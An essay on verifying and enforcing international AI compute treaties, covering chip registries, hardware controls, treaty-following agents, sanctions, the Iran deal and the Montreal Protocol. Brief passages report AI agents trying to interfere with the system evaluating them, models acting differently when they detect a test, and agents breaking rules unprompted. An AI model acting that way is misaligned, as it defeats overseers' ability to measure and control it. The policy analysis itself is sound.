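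Production records set a rough upper limit on what anyone could be hiding. Of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world, researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, this hidden stock could not grow, and inspectors would need to search for it only once. But as methods for developing AI improved, fewer and fewer of the hidden chips would be enough to defeat the agreement's purpose.

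### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a country is secretly breaking the cap in a given year. A monitoring method catches 90% of violations, but it also raises an alarm in 5% of the cases where the country is complying. In 1,000 yearly checks, 20 would involve a country that is cheating, and 18 of those would set off the alarm. The other 980 would involve a compliant country, and 49 of those would also set it off. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, would be real.

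A second source with the same error rates would confirm about 16 of the 18 real alarms but only two or three of the 49 false ones. When both sources raise an alarm, the chance of a violation is therefore 87%. When the second source finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%, which largely clears the accused. But governments that act only when both sources raise an alarm will miss 19% of violations instead of 10%.

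These figures assume the two sources make mistakes independently. A second alarm adds little information when both sources rely on the same evidence. Two analysts who study the same photograph will often make the same error, as will two agencies that rely on the same company's sales records.

Searching for hidden sites is harder still, because there are so many innocent ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 MW. If one in 20,000 were illegal, the same method would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Requiring a second independent source would reduce them to 50, and a third to two or three, but with three sources the chance of catching the real violator would drop to 73%.

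### What the available methods can show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six layers of verification that could provide this independent evidence, each of which could eventually confirm compliance by itself. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These last three could start with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal workforce. The technical layers need much more research before they could withstand a determined state.

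In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones a treaty needs most tend to be the least mature. The table summarises the main methods.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each new chip and where it should be | Older chips; what any chip is doing | Needs engineering, but no new science |
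| Location checks | Whether a working chip is where its owner says | Chips in transit or storage; what they are doing | Early versions exist |
| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a site has and whether they run | Undeclared sites; activity between visits | Ready |
| Workload checks | Whether chips are training a model, and how much computing they do | Undeclared sites | Basic checks ready; secure ones need research |
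| National intelligence | Undeclared sites and secret plans | Small sites; evidence may be too sensitive to share | In use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What insiders know | Projects with few or very loyal staff | Ready |

American export controls already give governments and companies a reason to develop some of these. A trusted server can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply, since no signal travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. Nvidia is building a version. In March 2026 a US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

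Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a simple way for an owner to show that it still has its chips. An inspector would pick chips at random by serial number and ask the owner to send them to a nearby embassy within a day or two. An honest owner could easily comply, and one that could not would face an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm that machines work, because a 2026 US indictment alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro deceived inspectors about equipment already smuggled to China.

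Knowing where chips are doesn't reveal what they are doing. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and data traffic with 95% accuracy, but only in tests where the operator cooperated. A more demanding check would have the developer save copies of the model as it trains. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether they got the same result. They could also compare the amount of computing the developer declared with the amount the site's electricity use implies. For such checks, inspectors need a trustworthy record of the data that went in and out of the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to make this record without a chip that both sides have to trust.

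Human inspectors might make much of this technology unnecessary, at least at first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often replace technical solutions that don't exist yet. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes furthest, proposing that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading laboratories, question employees, and read code, messages and computing logs. The companies already keep most of these records, so the inspectors would mainly need permission to see them.

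Sceptics reply that neither government would expose its companies' secrets in this way. AI Frontiers answers that both governments can probably steal those secrets already, through spying and hacking. That may be true, but occasional theft reveals less than reading everything every day. Inspectors could also weaken the agreement itself by bringing home the leader's methods, which would help the follower get closer and leave less time to respond to cheating.

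One possible compromise is to let an AI system read the code and report only whether it breaks the rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes this among 28 ways to check a ban on research. However, both governments would have to trust the AI reviewer and be sure that it saw all the code.

Undeclared research is the hardest thing to find. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power to develop about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on people willing to report secret projects they knew about.

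Scher suggests paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants from a closed state would also need asylum for themselves and their families. But a secret project that left most of its research to AI would have few human witnesses. Scher sees one advantage in this, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than closely monitoring people.

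### How nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's programme

Before 1991 the IAEA mainly checked the nuclear material and sites that governments had declared. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and passed these checks while secretly working on a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that inspectors visited regularly. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the agency's mechanical, site-by-site approach.

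In 1997 the agency's board approved a remedy, a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on producing nuclear fuel, its manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also take environmental samples, which laboratories test for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

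The agency also now judges each country's nuclear activities as a whole, comparing what the government has declared with satellite images, trade data and scientific papers. This means a declaration can be suspicious because of what it leaves out, even if everything in it is true.

The protocol's main limit is that each state decides whether to accept it. Iran had not accepted it when its secret nuclear work came to light in 2002, and applied it voluntarily only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. Even where the protocol applies, inspectors can't go anywhere at any time, and their rights are narrower away from declared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has stricter rules. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power.

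An AI agreement should include these wider rights from the start, so that nobody can comply with the basic treaty while refusing the part that covers undeclared sites. Even then, AI inspectors would lack one of the best tools nuclear inspectors have, which is testing for the particles that uranium enrichment leaves behind. A laboratory may identify those particles years later, whereas a finished training run leaves little except records, electricity bills and the model itself.

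Iraq also shows how a government can fail to prove that it has complied. In 1991 it destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons without inspectors present, so it could not prove later that they were gone. In early 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Under an AI agreement, similar doubts could arise over chips that an owner claims to have lost or scrapped. A government that wants others to believe it has scrapped old chips should destroy them in front of inspectors.

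### Could chips enforce the agreement themselves?

Governments could try to make violations impossible instead of looking for them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, describes a small extra processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a protective case. The processor could record what the chip does or stop it from doing certain things, and these two uses would support different kinds of agreement.

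In a verification-only agreement, the processor produces evidence of compliance, and each government keeps full control of its own chips. In a rule-enforcing agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as a training run above the cap. All or most member governments must provide cryptographic signatures to change the rules, so no government can leave on its own and immediately start racing.

Aarne and Petrie think the rule-enforcing version would probably be less stable than the verification-only one, though it sounds safer. A government that breaks a verification-only agreement can immediately put all its chips to forbidden use, but its rival can do the same as soon as it notices, which keeps the first government's lead small. Under a rule-enforcing agreement, a government might spend years secretly preparing to escape the restrictions. When it did, its rival's chips would still be restricted,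 and freeing them could take a long time. The first government could also refuse to sign any change to the rules.

Their model shows why this head start matters. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each government, winning a race is worth V, and losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let h be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first to defect wins if it doesn't. Neither government gains by defecting as long as

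V × (1 − h) × w < 1.

If V = 1.5 and h = 0.1, the agreement holds when w, the first defector's chance of winning, is below 74%. If that chance is 60% under a verification-only agreement and 80% under a rule-enforcing one, the left side is 0.81 for the verification-only agreement and 1.08 for the rule-enforcing one, so only the verification-only agreement is stable. It fails too if the value of victory, V, is 2.

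The two win rates are invented, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model is simple. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, so racing looks worse in the model than it would to many governments. But the comparison between the two kinds of agreement depends on whether secret preparation would give a larger lead when the rival's chips are locked, not on that assumption.

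Enforcement would be better than verification if a few hours of unrestricted computing could bring a decisive advantage, because even a rival's quick response would come too late and only chips that blocked the work would help. Aarne and Petrie thought such a rapid gain implausible in April 2025. It is harder to dismiss now that AI systems have become much better at research, although nothing yet suggests that hours would be enough. A verification-only agreement can also unravel very fast, because both sides keep large stocks of unrestricted chips.

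### Who would hold the off-switch?

Chips could also require a licence that governments renew regularly. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari thinks such off-switches still need research. Shared control, under which several governments must approve a training run before it can start, is still a concept with no prototype.

The politics may be harder than the engineering. If chips need continuing approval from both Washington and Beijing, either government could threaten to shut down the other's data centres during a dispute over trade or Taiwan. If a shutdown instead requires both governments' consent, a government accused of cheating could block it. A majority vote among three powers would let any two act against the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips without a valid licence should still be able to do small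 tasks and run approved models. A veto would then stop AI research without cutting off hospitals and businesses, but early versions of the technology probably couldn't restrict chips this selectively.

Each government would also have to trust hardware that its rival may have designed or built. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could develop the processor together, or fit two processors, one from each side, which must agree before the chip will run. Inspectors could also test one in every 1,000 finished devices. This would give them a 63% chance of finding at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000, and a 95% chance if the batch had 3,000. But testing helps only if the inspectors can recognise the flaw.

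Ansari argues that the hardware must make cheating cost companies more than complying and ensure that tampering by a state leaves traces inspectors can find, but that it doesn't have to be tamper-proof. This standard is reasonable for verification but less reassuring for a rule-enforcing agreement, because finding traces afterwards won't take away the cheater's head start.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because a device that checks a training run has to handle the developer's code and data, which may have commercial or military value. The device could encrypt this information and report to inspectors only whether the run complied, but Ansari thinks no system can offer both perfect privacy and perfect verification. Governments would have to decide how much uncertainty about compliance to accept to protect their secrets.

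The hardware would also age. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies need 18 months to four years to develop such controls and another four years to get them into enough data centres, or five and a half to eight years in total. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the first cap built into the chips could be out of date before most data centres had them. Updating it would require the members' signatures, and a member that preferred the existing, looser limit could withhold its own. Some of the cryptography is fixed in the chip, so if it became insecure, owners would have to replace the hardware.

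An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely at first on inspectors, chip records and intelligence. Members could add chip-based controls as they replace their hardware, beginning with controls that only provide evidence.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments could also build the rules into the AI systems that work for them. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that obey their government unless an action would violate a particular treaty. An agent told to start a training run would look up the relevant articles, consider how they might apply, and estimate the chance of a breach. It would refuse if that chance were higher than the treaty allows.

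The case for this gets stronger as AI agents replace officials and researchers. A person who receives an illegal order may object to it, fear prosecution or go to the press. A merely loyal agent would have no reason to do any of these. It might even break a treaty without being told to if it calculated that its government would benefit. Other governments could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the violation, and would probably assume the worst.

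AI systems can already write competent arguments about international law. In 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a prestigious contest for law students. The judges gave them average to superior scores, though the legal analysis was weaker than the organisation and writing. It is less clear whether such systems would reliably follow the law. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary law, then use a different one to reach their answer. Even an agent that did well in tests might not refuse a real unlawful order, since it might behave differently when it detects a test.

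Other governments would still need to check which agents a country was using and whether an update had removed the restriction. The proposal in *Treaty-Following AI* is therefore more useful for helping a government that wants to comply but can't supervise millions of agents than for stopping one that intends to cheat. It could prevent an overeager agent from exceeding the cap in a declared data centre. But if a government ran unrestricted agents on hidden chips, the other parties would have to find the chips.

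## What response to violations keeps the other parties in?

When inspectors find a hidden data centre, the other governments must decide how to respond. Doing too little invites more cheating, but doing too much may destroy an agreement that the cheating had only damaged. The strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", and scholars still disagree about whether the response should include punishment.

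### Do treaties need punishments?

In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments keep most of their treaties and seldom break them on purpose. In their view, violations usually happen because treaty language is ambiguous, some governments lack the money or staff to do what they promised, and the social and economic changes a treaty calls for take time. Punishment fixes none of these problems, so they wanted treaty bodies to manage compliance instead, by settling disputes over what the rules mean, giving technical and financial help, and making each party's conduct easier to see.

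The best-known reply to this "managerial" school is Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They accept that compliance is high, but think this is because most treaties ask governments to do little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance may therefore be weak evidence of cooperation.

In one model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them. Each has to threaten two periods of retaliation to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because as cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

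The repeated game with a two-year detection lag gives a similar pattern. Suppose that once cheating is detected, both sides race for a while and then return to the compute cap. If successful cheating is worth 5 a year, a race of about two and a half years is enough to deter it. If it is worth 8, the race has to last more than eight years, and if it is worth 11, about 26 years. Above roughly 11.5, no race is long enough to deter cheating.

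In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) looked for the same relationship in 50 environmental agreements that were in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or other means of enforcement. Downs and two colleagues scored each agreement for the strength of its enforcement and its depth, meaning how much its members had changed their behaviour since signing. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74.

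Downs calls the depth measure "admittedly crude". It counts even changes that would have happened without the agreement. It also measures what agreements achieved rather than what they demanded, so a strict agreement that everyone ignored would count as shallow. The correlation can't show whether enforcement made deep cooperation possible or whether governments that already meant to change were also more willing to accept penalties.

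The sample contains no arms control treaties, and these are where the enforcement school's case is weakest. Downs and colleagues concede that the INF Treaty and the treaties of the early 1990s on conventional forces and long-range nuclear weapons made real cuts without formal penalties. They discount these treaties because the Soviet political system that built the weapons soon disappeared. But the INF Treaty was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up. A better defence of their theory is that each side could rearm if the other cheated, which is a penalty even if no treaty mentions it.

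Both schools can cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but for more than two decades ships discharged three to thirty times the legal limit or more. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water instead. The tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, but compliance was almost perfect. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. An AI agreement could do the same by regulating things inspectors can see, such as where chips are, and by letting members withhold something valuable from an owner whose records don't match.

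Some breaches of an AI agreement will fit the managerial account. A data centre may misreport its computing power by accident, or a ministry may not know what its companies are training. These breaches call for help and clarification, but a government running a secret training project needs neither. Downs adds that a cheat can use ambiguity as an excuse, and that if violators receive money, other members may conclude that breaking the rules is rewarded.

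### Why governments hesitate to punish

Punishing a violator also hurts the governments that do it. Sanctions reduce their own trade, and in a large agreement each member would rather leave the job to somebody else. If the only available punishment is to abandon the agreement, the compliant members together may lose more than the violator. Suppose ten countries share a compute cap, each would lose 2 units of benefit a year if it collapsed, and one of them cheats. If the others ended the cap in response, the cheater would lose 2 units a year and the other nine would lose 18 in total.

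A powerful state can often block a penalty against itself or an ally. Binding sanctions from the UN Security Council need nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for AI, could therefore each veto UN sanctions against themselves for breaking an AI agreement.

Governments may also punish the wrong country. If each side retaliates for every apparent violation, a false alarm can start a cycle of retaliation in which both believe they are responding to the other's cheating. Downs recommends demanding more evidence before punishing and making the penalty larger to compensate for the cheats who escape. In the monitoring example with 1,000 yearly checks, waiting for a second, independent alarm cuts the number of innocent countries punished from 49 to two or three. It also lets more cheats escape,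 but the penalty needed to deter them rises only from 1.11 to 1.23 times what they stand to gain. Waiting is politically difficult, though, because a leader looks weak until the second alarm arrives.

Penalties could also weaken other reasons to comply. Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, points to studies of private contracts in which the threat of outside sanctions seems to crowd out voluntary cooperation. It is uncertain whether governments react as people do. Penalties may also deter states from joining, though Downs found in 21 environmental agreements that enforcement was less of an obstacle to expansion than critics claim.

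### Which responses can an agreement survive?

The table compares four responses that stop short of ending an agreement.

| Response | Example | Advantage | Problem for a compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate reciprocity | The United States withheld its own data after Russia stopped sharing data under New START | Needs no court or council | Matching a forbidden training run creates a second dangerous model |
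| Graduated measures | A request for an explanation, then an inspection, then penalties | Honest mistakes cost little | A site with 10,000 chips can reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours |
| Automatic sanctions | The World Trade Organization's rules allow retaliation unless every member objects | One ally can't protect the violator | A mistaken finding also takes effect automatically |
| Suspension of benefits | Ports detain tankers without a certificate | Easy to reverse once the violator complies | Useless against a state that doesn't need the benefit |

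Downs and colleagues point out that, to deter violations, a penalty has to outweigh what the violator gained, which may be much more or much less than the harm to anyone else. A reciprocal response may therefore seem fair but fail to deter. The penalty also doesn't have to be of the same kind as the violation. A government could answer a forbidden training run by halting chip deliveries or talks on another subject.

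Graduated measures have a good record in small communities. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found them in many of the fishing grounds, pastures and irrigation systems that villagers had managed successfully for generations. A first offender faced a small penalty, and only those who persisted faced exclusion. A compute cap would allow less time to escalate, so the first step would have to be the most urgent one. The parties could agree that an owner must switch off a disputed cluster within hours while inspectors investigate. This would keep a violator from finishing the prohibited work. If the owner had been honest, the other parties could compensate it for the lost computing time.

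The trade regime shows the effect of making sanctions automatic. Under its original rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once in almost five decades. After the World Trade Organization took over in 1995, rulings stood unless every member, including the winner, rejected them. Downs and colleagues conclude from the negotiating history that governments would not have accepted the new organisation's deeper trade commitments without this change. Two decades later, the diplomats who negotiated with Iran reversed a veto in the same way.

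### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. Iran promised that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also shut down about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and accepted wider inspections. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other parties lifted or suspended their nuclear sanctions.

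The agreement's penalty clause, known as "snapback", was unusually strong. If any party formally complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran. The agreement had no comparable penalty for violations by the other side, so if the United States broke its promises, Iran's main remedy was to stop keeping its own.

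President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept within its limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. The American sanctions that followed also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, so European businesses left the country even though their governments wanted to save the agreement. Britain, France and Germany created a payment channel to keep some trade going, but it completed only one transaction.

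Iran kept complying for about a year and then began to break the limits in steps. In 2019 it exceeded the cap on its stockpile, then the cap on enrichment, and resumed enrichment at its underground Fordow plant. It presented each step as a reversible response to the missing benefits. In 2021 it enriched uranium to 20% and then to 60%, and ended the wider inspections. The steps didn't bring the benefits back, but they gave Iran experience with advanced centrifuges that no later agreement could undo, and they alarmed the governments Iran hoped to pressure. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most of the Security Council held that it had lost that right by leaving.

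On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, so Iran's violations were not limited to its response to the American exit. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran suspended inspections in July. Britain, France and Germany offered to leave UN sanctions lifted if Iran restored full inspections, accounted for its enriched uranium and negotiated seriously with Washington. RFE/RL's *Nuclear Inspectors Return To Iran But Unlikely To Stop Snapback Sanctions* reported that Iran repeatedly refused direct talks and warned that snapback would probably end its cooperation with the agency. The three governments triggered snapback at the end of August, and the sanctions returned a month later.

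Russia and China could not stop snapback, as its designers intended. But both declared the restored sanctions invalid, and the mechanism could not make them apply the sanctions or make Iran readmit inspectors.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed, and then the United States and Iran signed a memorandum. According to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States waived some sanctions without permanently ending them. The memorandum did not settle the main disputes, and the two countries were still exchanging strikes in December.

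In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. The board had put off the referral three times since its non-compliance finding, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Because snapback had already been used, any permanent member of the Council could veto new sanctions, and Russia and China had both voted against the referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

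The inspectors now know much less than they did before the attacks. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports the agency's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the strikes of June 2025. That would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and it is unclear how much survives. Since the strikes, the agency has inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. It does not know exactly where another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, is located, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The National's *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (2026) reports that on 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty "did not protect our programme" and that whether to change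 the country's nuclear doctrine was now a legitimate question.

Critics of the 2015 deal reply that its main limits would have expired by 2031 anyway, and nobody can know what Iran would have done then. But whatever Iran intended, the deal was flawed because it had an elaborate penalty for Iran, the weaker party, and none for the United States, whose exit removed most of what Iran gained by staying. A deal between Washington and Beijing would be more balanced, because China can hurt the United States economically and militarily in ways Iran never could.

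### Public listing by the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) pressures governments without relying on a treaty. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, founded it in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and the FATF later added standards against terrorist financing. Experts from other countries assess each member's laws and how well they work in practice, then publish the results. The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" with a plan for fixing them, and removes it after a visit confirms that it has done so. The worst cases, which have included Iran and North Korea, go on a "black list", and the FATF asks governments to take protective measures against them.

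When the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) lists a country, banks do much of the enforcement. They treat customers from that country as riskier and check them more closely or turn them away, so the governments that made the list don't have to organise sanctions. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Since the FATF lists countries that already have problems, some of the decline might have happened anyway. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to outlaw terrorist financing, especially if they depended on international markets.

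Passing laws is also easier than stopping criminals. Ronald Pol, a critic of the system, estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Banks that fear penalties have cut off charities and remittance companies, and some governments have used the rules against their opponents. The FATF also treats powerful countries more gently. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF did not list the country. After the invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership but did not blacklist the country, despite Ukraine's request.

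A similar body for AI could publish a list of countries that fail to supervise their developers, and chip sellers, cloud companies and investors could respond as banks do. That might work well on a mid-sized country that depends on imported chips. It would do little to the United States, or to China if it made its own chips. The reviews are also years apart, which suits banking law better than AI, which can outgrow a cap in that time.

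### Warning signs and automatic brakes

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former chair of the FATF's risk group, proposes an agreement that would work without trust. She argues that the US and Chinese governments needn't agree about privacy, censorship or military uses, because neither gains from losing control of an AI system. They should agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in how much AI research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual growth in computing power. If these signs showed that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, developers would have to slow or pause specified work before reaching the dangerous capability.

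The brake has an advantage over punishment because it doesn't require proof that anyone cheated. Both countries would stop for a shared reason, and neither would have to admit fault. Wagman accepts that verification can't be perfect and aims only to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that countries are better off complying.

The main difficulty is that a developer sees most of these signs first and has reason not to report them. Even an "automatic" brake needs somebody to decide that a sign has appeared. Wagman cites an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If that incident counts as a sign, the brakes should already be on. If it doesn't, the two governments have to agree on how much worse an incident must be, and the one that is behind will usually prefer a lower threshold than the one that is ahead.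 They could reduce this problem by writing numerical thresholds into the agreement and letting outside evaluators work inside the companies and take the measurements.

### Coercion and the threat of sabotage

MIRI's draft treaty goes much further. Scher and colleagues list economic sanctions and visa bans among the ways to bring reluctant countries in, and would have members "disrupt" the development of superintelligence if necessary. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could either persuade other developers to join or suppress their projects enough to make them harmless. This is consistent with their premise that a single outside project could kill everyone.

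The threat of a collective penalty is least useful against the United States and China, the countries that matter most, because each could veto a penalty against itself. Using force against other countries risks escalation, and a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty might treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war. The UN Charter also allows a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a treaty can't remove that protection from a country that never signed it.

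Some writers think the threat of sabotage could restrain AI development without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each government warns its rivals that it would sabotage any project close to giving one of them a decisive advantage, so nobody gains by racing ahead. Such deterrence requires little trust, and it gives a government a response to a secret project besides protesting or starting its own.

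Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that this would stay stable. Each side has to see what the other is building and be able to stop it. That is plausible while leading projects need many thousands of chips in known buildings, but less so if better methods let projects run on fewer chips. Security would also have to be weak enough for a rival government to get in and strong enough to keep terrorists out. They rate the risk of war as high.

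Even a small yearly risk adds up over the decades an agreement is supposed to last. If sabotage and the responses to it carried a 5% chance of war each year, the chance of at least one war in 20 years would be 64%. Governments might also misread events, for example by blaming a rival when a software fault causes a training run to fail, or by mistaking a commercial model for a military one.

An attack can also destroy the evidence that a later agreement would need. Strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged its three main enrichment plants, but inspectors still can't account for its enriched uranium. In November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the IAEA had lost track of the material for a year and a half, in a joint statement quoted in The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections*. The parameters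 of a trained AI model would be even harder to find after an attack, because its owner could copy them to another site beforehand.

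## What makes staying in worth more than leaving?

Penalties and threats of sabotage discourage members from breaking or leaving an agreement. An agreement is more secure if members also get something from it that they would lose by leaving. The most complete example is the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The best known of these substances are CFCs, cheap gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam.

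The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, which amounts to universal membership (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025). They have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances (KT Press, *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions*, 2026). If current policies hold, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

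A treaty can have many members and still achieve little. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, compares the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. China and India joined Kyoto because it didn't require them to cut emissions, and Russia joined because it received more emission allowances than it needed. Canada agreed to a cut, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target, and the treaty had no effective penalty. A treaty has to attract members, substantially change what they do, and get them to comply. Barrett finds that improving one of these usually worsens another. For example, after the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan insisted on more generous accounting rules before they would join, which weakened the treaty.

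### What the Montreal Protocol offered its members

Developing countries got a ten-year grace period, during which they could use more of the controlled gases, but they eventually had to reach the same end point as rich countries. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich members pay the extra costs that developing countries incur in complying. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

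A country that missed its targets could expect help first. Under a procedure the parties adopted in 1992, a small Implementation Committee examines the problem and recommends a remedy. The possible measures start with technical and financial assistance, continue with warnings and end with suspension of rights under the treaty.

Industry had its own reasons to cooperate. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and were also in the best position to develop and sell the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market when it closed the old one. Barrett also thinks it mattered that the cuts were permanent, because companies invest in a new technology only if they expect demand for it to last.

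Payments can backfire if they reward the wrong thing. Making one common refrigerant produces HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as a by-product. Under Kyoto, factories could earn credits for destroying it, and Barrett cites a calculation that these credits were worth almost twice as much as the refrigerant. Factories therefore had a reason to make more refrigerant so they could destroy more HFC-23. An AI agreement that paid countries to switch off data centres could similarly encourage them to build more.

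The fund also depends on donors who may lose interest. In November 2026 the treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The parties agreed on $695 million, 28% less than in the previous three years, and EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that $335 million of it was left over from earlier contributions. The unspent money gives some support to the American argument that the last budget was too high, which EIA, an environmental campaign group, had reported a year earlier. But many delegates thought the new budget was too small.

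### How trade limits make joining worthwhile

The protocol bans trade between members and non-members in the controlled gases and in products that contain them. To see how this changes a government's choice, suppose 100 identical countries are deciding whether to join. Joining costs a country 10, and its cuts are worth 1 to every country, including itself. If all 100 join, each gains a net 90. But a country that stayed out while the other 99 joined would gain 99, which is 9 more.

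Now add the trade ban, and suppose that every pair of countries on opposite sides of it loses 0.3 each. If m other countries have joined, an outsider loses 0.3m in trade and a member loses 0.3(99 − m). Joining is worthwhile if

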